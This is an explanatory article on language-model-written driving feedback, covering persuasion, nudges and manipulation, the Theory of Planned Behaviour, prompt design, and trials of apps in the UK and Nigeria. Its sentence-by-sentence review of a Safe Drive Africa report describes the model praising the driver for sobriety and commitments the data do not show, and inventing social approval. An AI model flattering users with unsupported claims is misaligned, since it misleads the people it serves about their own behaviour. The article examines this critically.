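# Persuasive and supportive tone in AI-written behaviour-change feedback: the ethics of nudging and the use of the Theory of Planned Behaviour

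## What AI-written behaviour-change feedback is

Behaviour-change feedback is a message that tells a person about their own recorded behaviour in order to change it. Examples include a letter comparing a household's electricity use with last winter's and the note a fitness watch shows after an idle week. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of these messages. The people who build and study these systems disagree about how hard the model should push the reader.

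For example, a phone on a car's dashboard might record that the car slowed sharply six times in a week, four of them at the same roundabout. At the weekend, an app passes those figures to a language model, which writes the driver a short message with praise for keeping to the speed limits, a note that most of the hard braking happened at the roundabout, and a suggestion to come off the accelerator a little sooner. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen have built similar apps for drivers in the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Companies also sell such feedback. *Discovery uses AI to reduce risky driving* (Malinga, 2026) describes an AI driving instructor that a South African insurer added to its app in January 2026. The fleet-software company Motive offers employers a weekly coaching video for each driver, with an AI-generated script, voice and picture.

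### From sensor to message

In *Encouraging safer driving with NLG apps*, the Aberdeen computer scientist Ehud Reiter divides the process into four steps (NLG is natural language generation, the study of how computers write text). The app monitors the driving, finds unsafe incidents in the data, extracts the key messages, and presents them to the driver in a way that encourages change.

The first two steps require someone to decide when braking counts as harsh. For *SaferDrive*, an earlier Aberdeen project, Braun, Reiter and Siddharthan (2018) took their threshold from an insurer's app: 2 metres per second squared, or a loss of about 4.5 mph every second. The Nigerian app, described in *An End-to-End System for Culturally-Attuned Driving Feedback* (Thompson, Yi and Reiter, 2025), varies the threshold with speed, so gentler braking counts as harsh when the car is going faster. A count such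 as "six harsh brakings" therefore depends on the threshold used.

The system must then select which incidents to mention, because a week of driving produces far more than anyone will read about. Thompson, Baig and colleagues (2026), in *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All*, describe how the UK app DRIVINGBEACON does this. A commercial service supplies the car's speed and the legal limit along each trip, and map data adds the type of road and whether a school is near. Fixed rules then choose which incidents and which advice go into a draft. The app uses a language model only after this step. It sends the model a prompt (the written instructions and data a model receives before it produces text) containing the draft and a short profile of the driver: age group, usual driving environment, sensitivity to stress and preferred style of feedback. The app instructs the model to reword the draft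 without changing the numbers.

One published report shows how much wording can add to the numbers. The driver made a 12-mile motorway trip with a top speed of 86 mph where the limit is 70, about two miles of phone use, one harsh braking and two harsh accelerations. The report adds a warning to "a young man" that a driving ban could harm his independence and career, praise for braking harshly only once, and a suggestion to leave a few minutes earlier. Tone, emphasis and advice are separate choices, so the same facts could be given to him more bluntly, with the phone use first, or with no suggestion. The report's claim that he drives in a rush is an inference from the two accelerations, because phone sensors cannot detect rushing.

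Designers make these choices in different places. In the UK app, rules determine the advice, while the profile in the prompt shapes tone and emphasis. The Nigerian app relies more on its prompt, which asks for praise of safe habits, some acknowledgement of bad roads and traffic, and two or three practical actions. A second model then checks the draft. Emphasis can also depend on a commercial measure. According to Computer Weekly's *Motive AI Coach connected vehicle tech drives into UK*, Motive's coach picks out severe events that most affect the driver's score.

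### Persuasion, nudges and their neighbours

Arguments about whether a model should influence people at all centre on autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their actions by reasons they accept as their own. For example, a driver exercises autonomy when she reads feedback that she brakes late at a roundabout, thinks it over, and either decides to leave more room or concludes that the poor view there gives her little choice.

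Persuasion changes a person's beliefs, values or feelings about an option. A message explaining that hard braking gives the car behind less time to stop is persuasion, and the driver can weigh the point and reject it. A nudge, as defined by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or significantly changing their economic incentives. A phone that silences notifications by default once the car moves, with one tap to turn them back on, is a nudge. It can work even if the driver's opinion of texting at the wheel never changes.

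Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. For example, an app might learn that a driver worries about his daughter and put her name beside every braking event, though she was never in the car. Accounts differ on whether influence must be hidden or intended to count as manipulation. Coercion uses a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, as when an employer tells a driver with no other work that next week's shifts depend on a lower braking count. An insurance discount for smooth driving is an incentive, not manipulation or coercion, because it changes the price of driving badly.

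By these definitions most written feedback is persuasion, since it consists of claims and reasons. But a message's order, its timing and the way it expresses numbers are matters of presentation. A social comparison such as "you brake hard more often than most drivers on this road" gives the driver evidence, because if others manage without hard braking, the road probably doesn't require it. It also uses the discomfort of standing out, and the designer chose the comparison group that makes the driver stand out.

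Framing has the same double character. SaferDrive told speeding drivers that "Going 30 mph slower could shorten your braking distance by 108 yards." The team rejected the alternative, that the extra speed lengthened the distance by 108 yards, as patronising. The order of the report mattered more. SaferDrive searched each week's data for an improvement to open with, because of evidence that people find positive feedback more credible. Braun and colleagues describe a driver whose incidents rise by half overall while speeding falls by a fifth. The report opens with the fall in speeding. Their published procedure selects one comparison for the summary, so the summary could omit the overall rise. The driver may then think the week went well, even though every sentence in the report is true.

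The Aberdeen apps send drivers their feedback after a trip, or at the end of the day or week, because Reiter doesn't want anyone reading paragraphs while driving. A designer could also send a message just before Monday's commute, when the driver is most likely to remember it. That timing would be a nudge added to a persuasive message.

### Letters to smokers, reports to drivers

Computers were writing this kind of feedback long before language models. At the end of the 1990s, an Aberdeen team that included Reiter built STOP, a program that wrote letters to smokers. Each smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire about their habits, their reasons for liking and disliking cigarettes, and their intentions to quit. The program then assembled a four-page letter using rules that experts on smoking had helped to write. Smokers who wanted to stop but doubted they could got text meant to build their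 confidence, while those planning to stop within the month got practical advice.

Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, tested the program in a randomised trial with 2,553 smokers from six general practices. One group received a tailored letter, and another received a standard letter, essentially what the program produced from a blank questionnaire. The rest got a note of thanks. Six months later the researchers asked who had stopped, checked the answers with saliva tests, and counted as smokers everyone whose quitting they could not confirm.

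| Group | Confirmed as having stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 30 of 857 | 3.5% |
| Standard letter | 37 of 846 | 4.4% |
| No letter | 22 of 850 | 2.6% |

The trial detected no added benefit from tailoring. The standard letter did best, although its advantage over no letter was not quite statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups (P = 0.07). The trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers had expected 8% of smokers to quit without a letter and chose group sizes that could detect a rise to 13%, but the actual rates were far lower. But among heavy smokers who kept smoking, those who got the tailored letter were more likely to move closer to quitting than those who got no letter.

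At follow-up, 64% of people sent a tailored letter remembered receiving it, compared with 46% of those sent the standard letter, and more of them had kept it. But the tailored letter did not work better, so reports that users like a newer system's messages may not mean that those messages are more effective.

Reiter, Robertson and colleagues could not say why the letters failed. In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, they suggested that a letter from one's doctor might help whatever it says, or that a multiple-choice questionnaire might reveal too little about a smoker's life. They also suspected the theory behind STOP, the Stages of Change model, which sorts people by how ready they are to change. Under its rules, only about a third of the tailored letters explained how to stop smoking, while every standard letter did. Smokers who commented on the content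 complained most often about missing practical advice, so following a respected theory may have made the letters worse. Reiter, Robertson and Osman described the project in a 2003 paper, *Lessons from a failure*.

SaferDrive applied the approach to driving. Its developers had earlier shown 21 people the same driving data as text, as a map and as a score, and 13 preferred the text. The app then sent weekly reports to six drivers for four or five weeks, and Braun and colleagues compared speeding per kilometre in the first and last weeks. Five of the six improved, but the planned test found no significant change (p > 0.99). The sixth had driven only 2 km in the final week, so about two speeding incidents were enough to double that driver's rate. When the team excluded weeks under 10 km, the improvement was significant (p = 0.024). Harsh acceleration and braking did not change significantly either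 way.

Excluding a week with only 2 km of driving is reasonable, but deciding to do so after seeing the result weakens the evidence. The five comparison drivers, who received no feedback, were also the people whose data the team had used to build the app. The study mainly gave a reason to run a larger one.

### What language models changed

Programmers wrote SaferDrive's four versions of its opening sentence and its small stock of phrases like "keep up the good work". Making its tone sterner or gentler would have required new templates. With a language model, a designer can change a line in the prompt, and every driver's next report will have the new tone, in fluent wording that varies from week to week. Each additional reader also costs little. Kinnear's *From Pricing Risk to Preventing Harm* describes a six-month trial that compared short AI-written coaching messages with standard feedback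 from driving data among 5,000 insurance customers, more people than a team of human coaches could easily write to.

Designers gave up some control over wording when they moved from rules to prompts. In 2018 Braun and colleagues preferred hand-written rules partly because single words matter in a message meant to change behaviour, and rules let a programmer control individual words. A prompt does not guarantee any particular word, which is one reason the UK app uses its model only to paraphrase. Variety is limited too, since some UK drivers still asked for less repetitive wording. It is also unclear how much personalising messages helps, even now that it is easier. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) ask whether giving the model a personality improves any single message or only changes how people see the sender over many messages.

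A designer can also put a psychological theory into the prompt. The Nigerian app uses the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which traces behaviour to intention and to how able a person feels to act. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of chatbots for exercise, diet, smoking and similar habits. Developers named a theory or framework in 28 of them. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on patterns of thought, was the most common, in 13 studies. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change, appeared in six. The Theory of Planned Behaviour appeared in one, combined with four other theories. The review's search ended in March 2024 and more than half of the chatbots ran on ready-made platforms such as Google Dialogflow, so these counts mostly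 describe the generation of chatbots before language models.

### Three answers

If the figures for the driver with six hard brakings are correct and the app is about to send them to the model, what should the prompt ask for?

A designer could ask the model to persuade. The designer has already chosen the outcome, fewer instances of hard braking, and the model selects the reasons, praise and practical tips most likely to achieve it. The Nigerian app's weekly report takes this approach.

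The app could ask the model to support goals the driver already has. It would first need to find out what those are, perhaps a lower fuel bill or a more comfortable ride for a passenger who gets carsick, and the message would connect the roundabout to them. A driver who doesn't want to change anything would get very little encouragement to do so.

Or it could ask the model only to inform the driver, for example that they braked hard six times that week, four of them at one roundabout, and what risk or law applies. The Nigerian app's daily Tips come close to this. They cite the relevant regulation and the fine, though they end with a suggestion about how to drive. Even without the suggestion, someone would still have to decide which of the week's facts the driver sees.

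## The Theory of Planned Behaviour and how it becomes a prompt

Designers use the Theory of Planned Behaviour (TPB) to distinguish between people's reasons for a behaviour and to decide what a message should be about. For example, a message about saving fuel might change the mind of a driver who sees nothing wrong with braking late for a roundabout, but it would not help a driver who brakes late because a hedge hides the traffic.

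### From attitude to intention

The theory began as an answer to doubts about whether attitudes predict behaviour. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research and concluded that they probably do not. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen responded in 1975 with the theory of reasoned action, in which people form an intention based on their attitude and the pressure they feel from others, and then act on it.

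Armitage and Conner (2001) explain in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* that intending to act is enough only for things people can do at will. A smoker may sincerely intend to quit and fail because of cravings, or because everyone at work smokes. Ajzen therefore added perceived behavioural control, which is how able a person feels to carry out the behaviour, and set out the extended theory in *Theory of planned behavior* (1991).

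Attitude here means how favourably a person judges doing the behaviour, not how they feel about the subject in general. A driver can care about road safety and still dislike braking early. Subjective norm is the pressure a person feels from people who matter to them. Intention is how strongly the person plans to act, and Ajzen treats it as a sign of how hard they are willing to try. The stronger the intention, the more likely the behaviour, provided the person is actually able to do it.

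All the measurements have to concern the same specific behaviour. Ajzen writes that to predict donations to the Red Cross, a researcher must ask about donating to the Red Cross, not about giving money in general or helping the Red Cross. Similarly, a driver's opinion of "driving safely" would be little help in predicting how he approaches one roundabout on a Monday morning.

### The sums

Each of the three influences on intention comes from beliefs. An attitude comes from beliefs about what the behaviour leads to. Each belief counts according to how strongly the person holds it (b) and how good or bad they consider the outcome (e):

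A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + b₃e₃ + …

Subjective norm adds up the people or groups whose opinion might matter. For each, n is how far they want the person to do it and m is how much the person wants to comply:

SN = n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + n₃m₃ + …

Perceived behavioural control adds up circumstances. For each, c is how likely the person thinks it is and p is its power to help or hinder:

PBC = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃ + …

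Intention is then a weighted sum of the three:

I = w₁A + w₂SN + w₃PBC

Francis, Eccles and colleagues (2004), in *Constructing questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour*, provide scales for these sums. People rate the strength of a belief from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely) and its outcome from −3 (extremely undesirable) to +3 (extremely desirable). The scales for the other two sums are similar. In one example, a doctor considers whether to measure patients' blood pressure. The doctor scores 5 × −3 for patients who arrive in unsuitable clothes, 3 × −2 for feeling rushed and 2 × −3 for uncomfortable cuffs. The total is −27 on a scale that goes down to −63, so the doctor finds the task fairly difficult.

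The weights differ between behaviours and between groups of people. Researchers estimate them by regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce the intentions people report. This requires answers from many people, so the weights describe a group. An app can ask one driver about his beliefs, but it has to use weights estimated from other drivers' answers.

The weighted sum also simplifies the current theory, in which perceived control affects how much attitude and subjective norm count. *The Theory of Planned Behavior* (Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt, 2020) describes three studies by Francesco La Barbera and Ajzen, on voting, household waste and energy use. When people felt more in control, attitude tended to matter more for their intentions and subjective norm less.

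Perceived control also affects behaviour directly, not only through intention. Ajzen gives two reasons. First, if two people are equally keen to learn to ski, the confident one is more likely to keep at it. Second, a person's sense of control is often roughly accurate, so it can stand in for the real obstacles, which researchers seldom measure. Ajzen had originally expected control to matter mainly by helping people act on their intentions. But Armitage and Conner report that when he reviewed the evidence in 1991, only one study gave even marginal support to that idea, and he argued for the direct path instead.

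These two reasons call for different feedback. Encouragement may help a driver who can brake gently but doubts that he can, but a driver who can't see past the hedge is right to feel little control, and making him more confident could make him less safe.

According to the theory, everything else that influences behaviour works through these variables. Age, personality and upbringing, for example, affect behaviour by shaping what people believe and what they can do. The UK app's warning to "a young man" that a driving ban could harm his independence is therefore based on a guess that young men believe this, or care about their independence, more than other drivers do. Some psychologists think the theory's variables are not enough. *Theory of Planned Behavior*, an open textbook chapter by Ryan and Worthington, mentions habit and anticipated guilt as proposed additions.

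### One driver's attitude

Consider an invented driver who has two beliefs about braking gently on his way to work. The scores are only for illustration.

| Belief about braking gently | Strength | Evaluation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saves fuel | 6 | +2 | +12 |
| It makes me late | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| **Attitude before the message** | | | **−3** |
| It protects children near schools (added by the message) | 5 | +3 | +15 |
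| **Attitude after the message** | | | **+12** |

He starts out slightly against gentle braking. A message then persuades him that gentle braking protects children near schools, and his total rises to +12. He still thinks it makes him late, but he now has a stronger reason in its favour. The new total is modest, since the maximum for three beliefs is +63.

The designer could instead target his worry about being late. Suppose the app showed him that his gentler trips had taken no longer than the others, and the strength of his belief that gentler driving would make him late fell from 5 to 2. The product for that belief would go from −15 to −6, and with only the two original beliefs his total would be +6. Ajzen says in *Behavioral Interventions Based on the Theory of Planned Behavior*, a guide for designing such messages, that introducing a new belief is often easier than changing an old one.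 He also warns that changing one belief can change another in a way that cancels the effect. For example, a driver who starts picturing children stepping into the road might decide that braking hard saves them.

A message about something the driver hardly cares about changes little, however convincing it is. If he drives a company van, he might rate longer-lasting brake pads at 0 because his employer pays for them. A message could raise his belief that gentle braking spares the pads from 1 to 7, and the product of belief and rating would still be 0. If he cared a little, at +1, the same message would add 6 points, compared with 15 for the children.

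The weights on the three components work the same way. Suppose attitude has a weight of 0.5 and subjective norm a weight of 0.05, with everything measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how much people typically differ from the average). A message that raises attitude by one standard deviation then raises predicted intention by 0.5 standard deviations, while the same rise in subjective norm raises it by only 0.05.

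These scores depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is somewhat controversial, and the invented driver's answers show one reason. If belief strength also ran from −3 to +3, his 6 and 5 would become +2 and +1. Fuel would then score +4 and lateness −3, so his attitude before the message would be +1, in favour of gentle braking, instead of −3, against it. The message about children improves his attitude on both scales, but an app that chose its message by whether a driver's total was above or below zero would be relying on that arbitrary choice.

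### Asking drivers what they believe

In Ajzen's account, only the beliefs that come readily to mind guide what people do. A designer can't work these out by reasoning alone, so the guide begins with research on the people who will get the messages.

The designer first defines the behaviour, including its target, action, context and time. Ajzen's example in *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* is exercising for 20 minutes or more, three times a week, over the three months after surgery. For a driver, it might be slowing gradually for the roundabouts on the way to work over the next month. The phone records harsh brakings, but these result from how someone drives, and "fewer harsh brakings" doesn't name anything a person can do.

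Researchers then put open questions to a small sample of the group, about 25 people according to Francis and colleagues. Ajzen's questions cover the advantages and disadvantages of the behaviour, the feelings that go with it, who would approve or disapprove, who is most and least likely to do it themselves, and what would make it easy or difficult. Two researchers separately sort the answers into themes. Francis and colleagues suggest keeping enough of the most common themes to cover 75% of the beliefs people mentioned. Unlike STOP's multiple-choice questionnaire for smokers, open questions can bring up things the designer didn't think to ask about.

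The designer turns the themes into a questionnaire, gives it to a larger sample, and estimates how well attitude, subjective norm and perceived control each predict intention. Ajzen advises choosing which component to target by considering how much room each has to change and how strongly it predicts intention. If women already think highly of breast self-examination but doubt they can do it properly, a message praising its benefits is wasted, and the designer should work on perceived control. Predictive strength matters because changing a component that predicts intention is more likely to change intention.

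But he cautions against relying only on the weights. If almost everyone in a group feels little control, their answers hardly vary, so regression will give control a low weight even if raising it would help many of them. He advises that any component with room for change is a reasonable target, but one that also predicts intention is safer. The designer then tests whether the draft message changes the beliefs it targets.

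Etika, Merat and Carsten (2020), in *Do drivers differ in their attitudes on speed limit compliance*, followed much of this procedure in Nigeria. In three focus groups, drivers said that keeping to the speed limit was socially acceptable and had advantages, but that they still gained something personally from breaking it. They said their families, employers and the enforcement agencies wanted them to comply. Time pressure made complying harder. Bad roads made it easier, presumably because drivers can't go fast on them, and the questionnaire asked whether drivers struggled to comply when the roads were good. An outsider might have listed bad roads as an obstacle to safe driving. Potholes probably do make it harder to brake smoothly, so a list of beliefs about speeding can't simply be reused for braking.

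The researchers then gave the questionnaire to drivers at an oil and gas company with strict safety rules, and 68 men returned it. Attitude was the only component that significantly predicted their intention to keep to the speed limit, with a weight of 0.33 for driving at work and 0.50 for driving their own cars. The three components together accounted for 12% of the variation in intention at work and 24% in their own cars. Etika and colleagues concluded that campaigns for Nigerian drivers should target attitudes, for example by stressing the grief that speeding causes other families.

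The drivers' scores make that conclusion less secure. For private driving, attitude already averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for perceived control and 3.3 for subjective norm, so attitude had the least room for change. Twenty of the men also drove a test route in a hired car that logged their speed. Their median intention to comply was 5, the maximum, yet in the 50 km/h zone they typically exceeded the limit for 65% of the distance. Men who felt more in control sped less (correlation −0.50). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but for men who already intend to comply, advice on keeping to the limit when running late may be more useful than another reason to comply.

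Etika (2018), in *Developing an effective speed limit compliance intervention for Nigerian drivers*, also tested a speed awareness course based on the theory. Speeding fell, but the theory's variables didn't change substantially, so the course may have worked in a way the theory doesn't describe.

### Writing the theory into a prompt

A prompt could just tell a language model to use the Theory of Planned Behaviour. The model's training probably covered the theory, but the model would choose which beliefs to address based on general information about drivers. A designer who has done the research can write narrower instructions. The table gives one possible version for the driver at the roundabout. Its last row covers Ajzen's advice for people who already intend to change, which is to get them to plan specifically when, where and how they will act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such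 a plan an implementation intention.

| Construct | Instruction in the prompt | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Choose one consequence from the approved list and connect it to an event in this week's data. | "Each hard stop at the Mill Road roundabout costs you fuel when you speed up again." |
| Subjective norm | Mention other people's approval only if the driver has told the app about it. | "You told us your sister is happier in the car when you brake early." |
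| Perceived behavioural control | Suggest one small step for the next trip, and mention a time when the driver managed something similar. | "You slowed gently for it on Tuesday. Tomorrow, try coming off the accelerator at the petrol station." |
| Intention | Invite the driver to choose a time and place to try the step. | "Which morning this week will you try it?" |

Each instruction needs different information. For attitude, the designer has to supply true consequences that drivers care about. Ajzen's case for accuracy is partly practical. An exaggerated claim may work for a while, but people eventually notice that they aren't getting the promised results, and often go back to their old behaviour. An open instruction to "mention the benefits of gentle braking" lets the model promise fuel savings that the driver won't get.

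Subjective norm is the hardest to fill in, because a phone on the dashboard records nothing about what a driver's family thinks. Ryan and Worthington suggest correcting a mistaken belief about other people's views with a line like "I talked to your girlfriend, and she thinks you should meditate everyday", which a friend could say truthfully but an app couldn't. If the prompt asks for social approval and includes no facts about it, the model has to invent some or fall back on a phrase like "your loved ones want you home safe". A more honest option is to report that many drivers in the Nigerian focus groups say their families want them to keep to the limit, which is true whether or not this driver's family agrees.

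For control, Ryan and Worthington list several things a persuader can do, including removing the obstacle, pointing to other people who have managed it, and offering encouragement. Encouragement such as "You can do it!" is the easiest for a model to write and needs no data, but it leaves every obstacle in place. In the formula for control, a hedge at the roundabout keeps its likelihood and its power to hinder, whatever the message says about the driver's abilities. Suggesting that the driver leave home ten minutes earlier does make being in a hurry less likely, and is closer to the two or three practical actions specified in the Nigerian app's prompt.

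The prompt should also specify which part of the theory to target. A model given all four instructions will tend to follow them all, and the driver will get a message about fuel, his sister, the petrol station and his plans for the week. If the research pointed to control, the designer can ask for that part alone.

### Choices the theory doesn't settle

Even a careful prompt of this kind doesn't determine what the driver reads. Ajzen acknowledges that his theory offers only general guidelines and can't identify the most effective kind of intervention, which depends on the designer's experience and creativity.

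Tone is the clearest example. "You wasted fuel on six late stops this week" and "Most of your stops were smooth, and smoothing out the other six would save a little more fuel" concern the same belief. According to the theory, they should have different effects only if they lead the driver to rate differently how likely the saving is or how much it matters. The formulas don't predict how either sentence would change those ratings. A driver who takes offence at the blunt version might believe it less, and a driver who enjoys the praise might decide there is nothing to fix.

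Similarly, a longer list of benefits isn't necessarily more persuasive. Each extra favourable belief adds a positive product to the sum, but only if the driver takes it in and remembers it while driving. The formulas also leave out timing, although Ajzen's point about beliefs that come readily to mind is a reason to try sending a message shortly before a trip.

The designer must also decide how to change a belief. A message meant to convince a driver that gentle braking doesn't make him late could cite average journey times, compare two of his own trips, tell a story about another driver, or ask him to time himself for a week. Ajzen mentions newspaper advertisements, flyers, television messages and face-to-face discussion as possible methods, and says the choice between changing a belief's strength and changing how people value its outcome is a question for testing. When a prompt specifies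 only the belief, the model's default style determines the rest, so two apps with the same theory in their prompts could send very different messages.

### Prompts built from lists of techniques

Other designers start from a list of behaviour-change techniques. Researchers have catalogued 93 of them, including action planning, self-monitoring and feedback on outcomes, with a standard name and definition for each. A designer can put one of these definitions straight into a prompt without first finding out what the intended readers believe.

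Harrison (2024), in *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development*, used this approach to produce text messages urging people with type 2 diabetes to take their medication. An earlier review had identified 46 suitable techniques. For each one, Harrison's program sent a two-part prompt to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. One part told the model to act as a diabetes specialist and to write messages that were friendly and positive but professional, very short, and simple enough for an eighth grader (about 13 years old). The other part gave the technique's name and definition, along with examples and linked psychological constructs where the sources had them. Harrison also labelled all this material "a secret" in the prompt, apparently to stop the model from copying it into the messages.

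The model wrote 25 messages for each technique, 1,150 in all, for about seven US cents. Getting the prompt right took more than 300 attempts and about ten dollars. About 90% of the messages fitted into a single 160-character text. Only 60% met the reading-level target, but 81% did when Harrison left the word "medication" out of the calculation.

Harrison also compared the messages with a set that researchers had written for people at risk of diabetes. A program measured how similar the two sets were on each of the 31 techniques they shared. In 67% of cases, the human-written version of a technique was among the five closest matches, compared with about 16% expected by chance. So the messages did convey much of the intended technique. No patients received the messages, so the study can't show whether they lead people to take more medication.

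This kind of prompt specifies some things that the Theory of Planned Behaviour doesn't. Harrison's prompt sets the tone, length and vocabulary, and the technique determines how the message tries to bring about change. But the prompt doesn't help the designer decide which technique a particular person needs. For the problem-solving technique, the model wrote messages about side effects, forgetfulness and cost. These are plausible obstacles, but a patient who doubts that the pills work needs a different message. Ajzen's procedure is meant to identify that mismatch before anyone writes a message. A designer could combine the two approaches by learning from interviews that hurry is the main obstacle for drivers, then giving the model the definition of action planning and asking for a message about leaving earlier.

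Naming a technique in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the message will use it. For "feedback on outcomes of behaviour", the model produced lines such as "You are doing an amazing job!" and congratulated people on sticking to their medication, although the program had no record of whether they had taken it. A driving app does have records of people's behaviour, but its prompt has to include them for praise about a smooth week to count as feedback.

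## The case for instructing a model to persuade

A designer who wants a model to persuade has to show that the persuasion is worthwhile and treats the reader fairly. Safe Drive Africa, a Nigerian driving app, is the best example to argue from because its developers set out to persuade, chose the Theory of Planned Behaviour (TPB) for that purpose, and published a sample of the result.

### What drivers and officials asked for

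The developers first surveyed 80 people over two months. According to Thompson and colleagues, 51 of them were commercial, private or company drivers, and 29 were officials of the Federal Road Safety Corps, which regulates and polices Nigeria's roads. Drivers answered 25 questions and officials answered 11, some multiple-choice and some open-ended.

The respondents described four kinds of unsafe driving: breaking the rules, aggression, distraction and driving while tired. They blamed drivers' habits, including drinking, along with bad roads, heavy traffic and a lack of training. Training problems included little formal instruction, poor knowledge of the rules and difficulty reading road signs. Reiter adds that many Nigerian drivers have never passed a driving test. Of the 80 respondents, 78 supported an app that would monitor driving and give feedback, including at least 49 of the 51 drivers.

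That is strong support for feedback, but it doesn't show that drivers wanted persuasion. The drivers and officials called for education, awareness and stricter enforcement. The developers used the gaps in knowledge to justify one kind of message, and the complaints about habits to justify a second, persuasive kind.

The survey also departs from Ajzen's advice to ask drivers what they gain and lose by a specific behaviour, such as pulling away gently. Its themes are causes of unsafe driving in general. The answers helped the developers decide which behaviours to raise and which obstacles to acknowledge, but they are less useful for deciding which beliefs to change.

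The developers left some of the respondents' concerns, including tiredness and phone use, out of the feedback because the phone couldn't measure them. They also dropped speeding, although it made up 29.5% of the 154,230 unsafe events that Thompson and colleagues reported in 2025 from a pilot with 90 drivers. Speed-limit signs in Nigeria were often missing, inconsistent or undocumented, so a phone could record a car's speed without showing that the driver had broken a limit. The remaining behaviours were harsh acceleration, harsh braking, swerving and signs of drinking.

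### Tips and Reports

Safe Drive Africa has two kinds of message, and the developers control them differently.

The daily Tip explains a traffic law. If the app detects swerving, it uses that word to look up the relevant passage in a stored file built from the Nigerian Highway Code and the National Road Traffic Regulations. It then sends the passage to a model, with instructions to copy the regulation, penalty and fine exactly, invent none, and add a plain explanation and a practical step. One published Tip on swerving cites Regulation 167(1) and a fine of 50,000 naira or up to two years in prison, and ends with advice to look ahead and ease off the accelerator.

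The developers chose keyword lookup because a search by meaning might retrieve a regulation that resembles the right one but doesn't apply. In their 2025 paper, they describe the result as completely grounded in fact. The lookup ensures that the chosen passage goes into the prompt, but the driver still depends on the model to copy it correctly.

The weekly Report is the persuasive message. The app compiles the week's statistics: the number of unsafe events, the most common kind, one example with its date, time and road, the length and location of trips, and whether the driver seems to have been drinking. It sends these to gpt-4-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, with instructions based on the TPB. The instructions cover alcohol as well as the praise, sympathy and practical actions described earlier. If the app suspects drinking, the Report kindly but directly advises the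 driver not to drive after drinking and to plan another way home. Otherwise it praises the driver for staying sober.

A smaller and cheaper model, gpt-4o-mini, then revises the draft. It is instructed to check that the text is coherent, has a supportive tone, and covers the parts of the theory without naming them. The developers set both models to vary their wording as little as possible and capped each output at roughly 260 words. They added the second step mainly to catch factual inconsistencies. But the 2025 description says the second model receives the draft and a revision instruction, and doesn't mention the driver's statistics. Without those, the model could detect sentences that contradict each other but not a wrong number.

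### A published Report, sentence by sentence

Thompson and colleagues summarise the prompts without printing them, so the sample Report is the best evidence of what the instructions produce. It has fourteen sentences between a greeting and the signature "Your Driving Safety Specialist Agent". The developers don't label the sentences by component, so the labels in the middle column below are based on Ajzen's definitions.

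| Sentence | TPB component | Do the driver's data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commends the driver for "maintaining a zero alcohol level" | Attitude | Partly. The app estimates drinking from driving patterns and sometimes gets it wrong. It measures no alcohol level. |
| 2. Calls this a significant achievement on West African roads | Perceived control | No. The data don't show that staying sober was difficult for this driver. |
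| 3. Praises a "commitment to sober driving" that sets a high standard | Attitude, with a hint of subjective norm | No. The driver may never drink. |
| 4. Mentions busy streets, rough patches, weather and "area boys" (young men who demand money from motorists) | Perceived control | Mostly no. The app records where trips took place, but the listed statistics don't include weather or harassment. |
| 5. Says these conditions make the driver's safe habits more crucial | Attitude | No. The next sentence reports unsafe driving. |
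| 6. Reports six harsh accelerations, one at 07:42 on Ikorodu Road | None; this is the record | Yes, though "notable" is the model's description of the example. |
| 7. Warns that sudden speed changes on busy roads can cause accidents | Attitude | It needs none. This is a general claim about driving. |
| 8. Advises a steady pace and gradual acceleration | Perceived control | Yes. It follows from the six events. |
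| 9. Adds that this improves safety and the vehicle's efficiency | Attitude | It needs none. |
| 10. Observes that afternoon trips seem to have the most incidents | None; this is the record | Possibly. The Reports cover trip timing, but the one dated event happened in the morning. |
| 11. Suggests planning routes to avoid heavy traffic | Perceived control | Partly. The statistics don't show that traffic caused the events. |
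| 12. Suggests relaxing before a trip to avoid rushed decisions | Perceived control | No. A phone can't detect rushing. |
| 13. Encourages the driver to keep up the good work | Intention | Partly, given the six events. |
| 14. Suggests the driver's choices can inspire other people | Subjective norm, loosely | No. The app has no information about those people. |

The sixth to ninth sentences are the most useful. They describe an event on a road the driver knows and give him a reason to care about it, something to do differently and a further benefit. All of this is either in the record or true of driving generally, and he can disagree with any of it.

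The other sentences are weaker, partly because the instructions require information the app doesn't have. The last sentence, for example, is about the driver's influence on other people, while subjective norm is about their influence on him. The revising model has to confirm that the Report covers the theory, and a vague compliment is an easy way to meet that requirement. The advice also doesn't suit every driver, since someone driving to the office can change route but a bus driver usually can't. Encouragement may strengthen intention, but Ajzen advises having people who already want to change choose a time and place to act, and the Report doesn't do this.

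A better prompt could fix most of this by specifying one consequence and one step, dropping the instruction to cover every component, and allowing praise only for things the app has recorded. The case for persuasion should be judged by the feedback such a prompt could produce, and the sample shows that naming a theory isn't enough to produce it.

### The cost of saying nothing

Thompson and colleagues cite a figure of more than 5,000 road deaths a year in Nigeria. If better driving prevented 1% of those deaths, about 50 fewer people would die each year, and a weekly message costs very little to generate. Reiter, who worked on the unsuccessful letters to smokers, considers driving a more promising subject than smoking or diet. Sensors can collect the data, and most unsafe driving doesn't involve an addiction.

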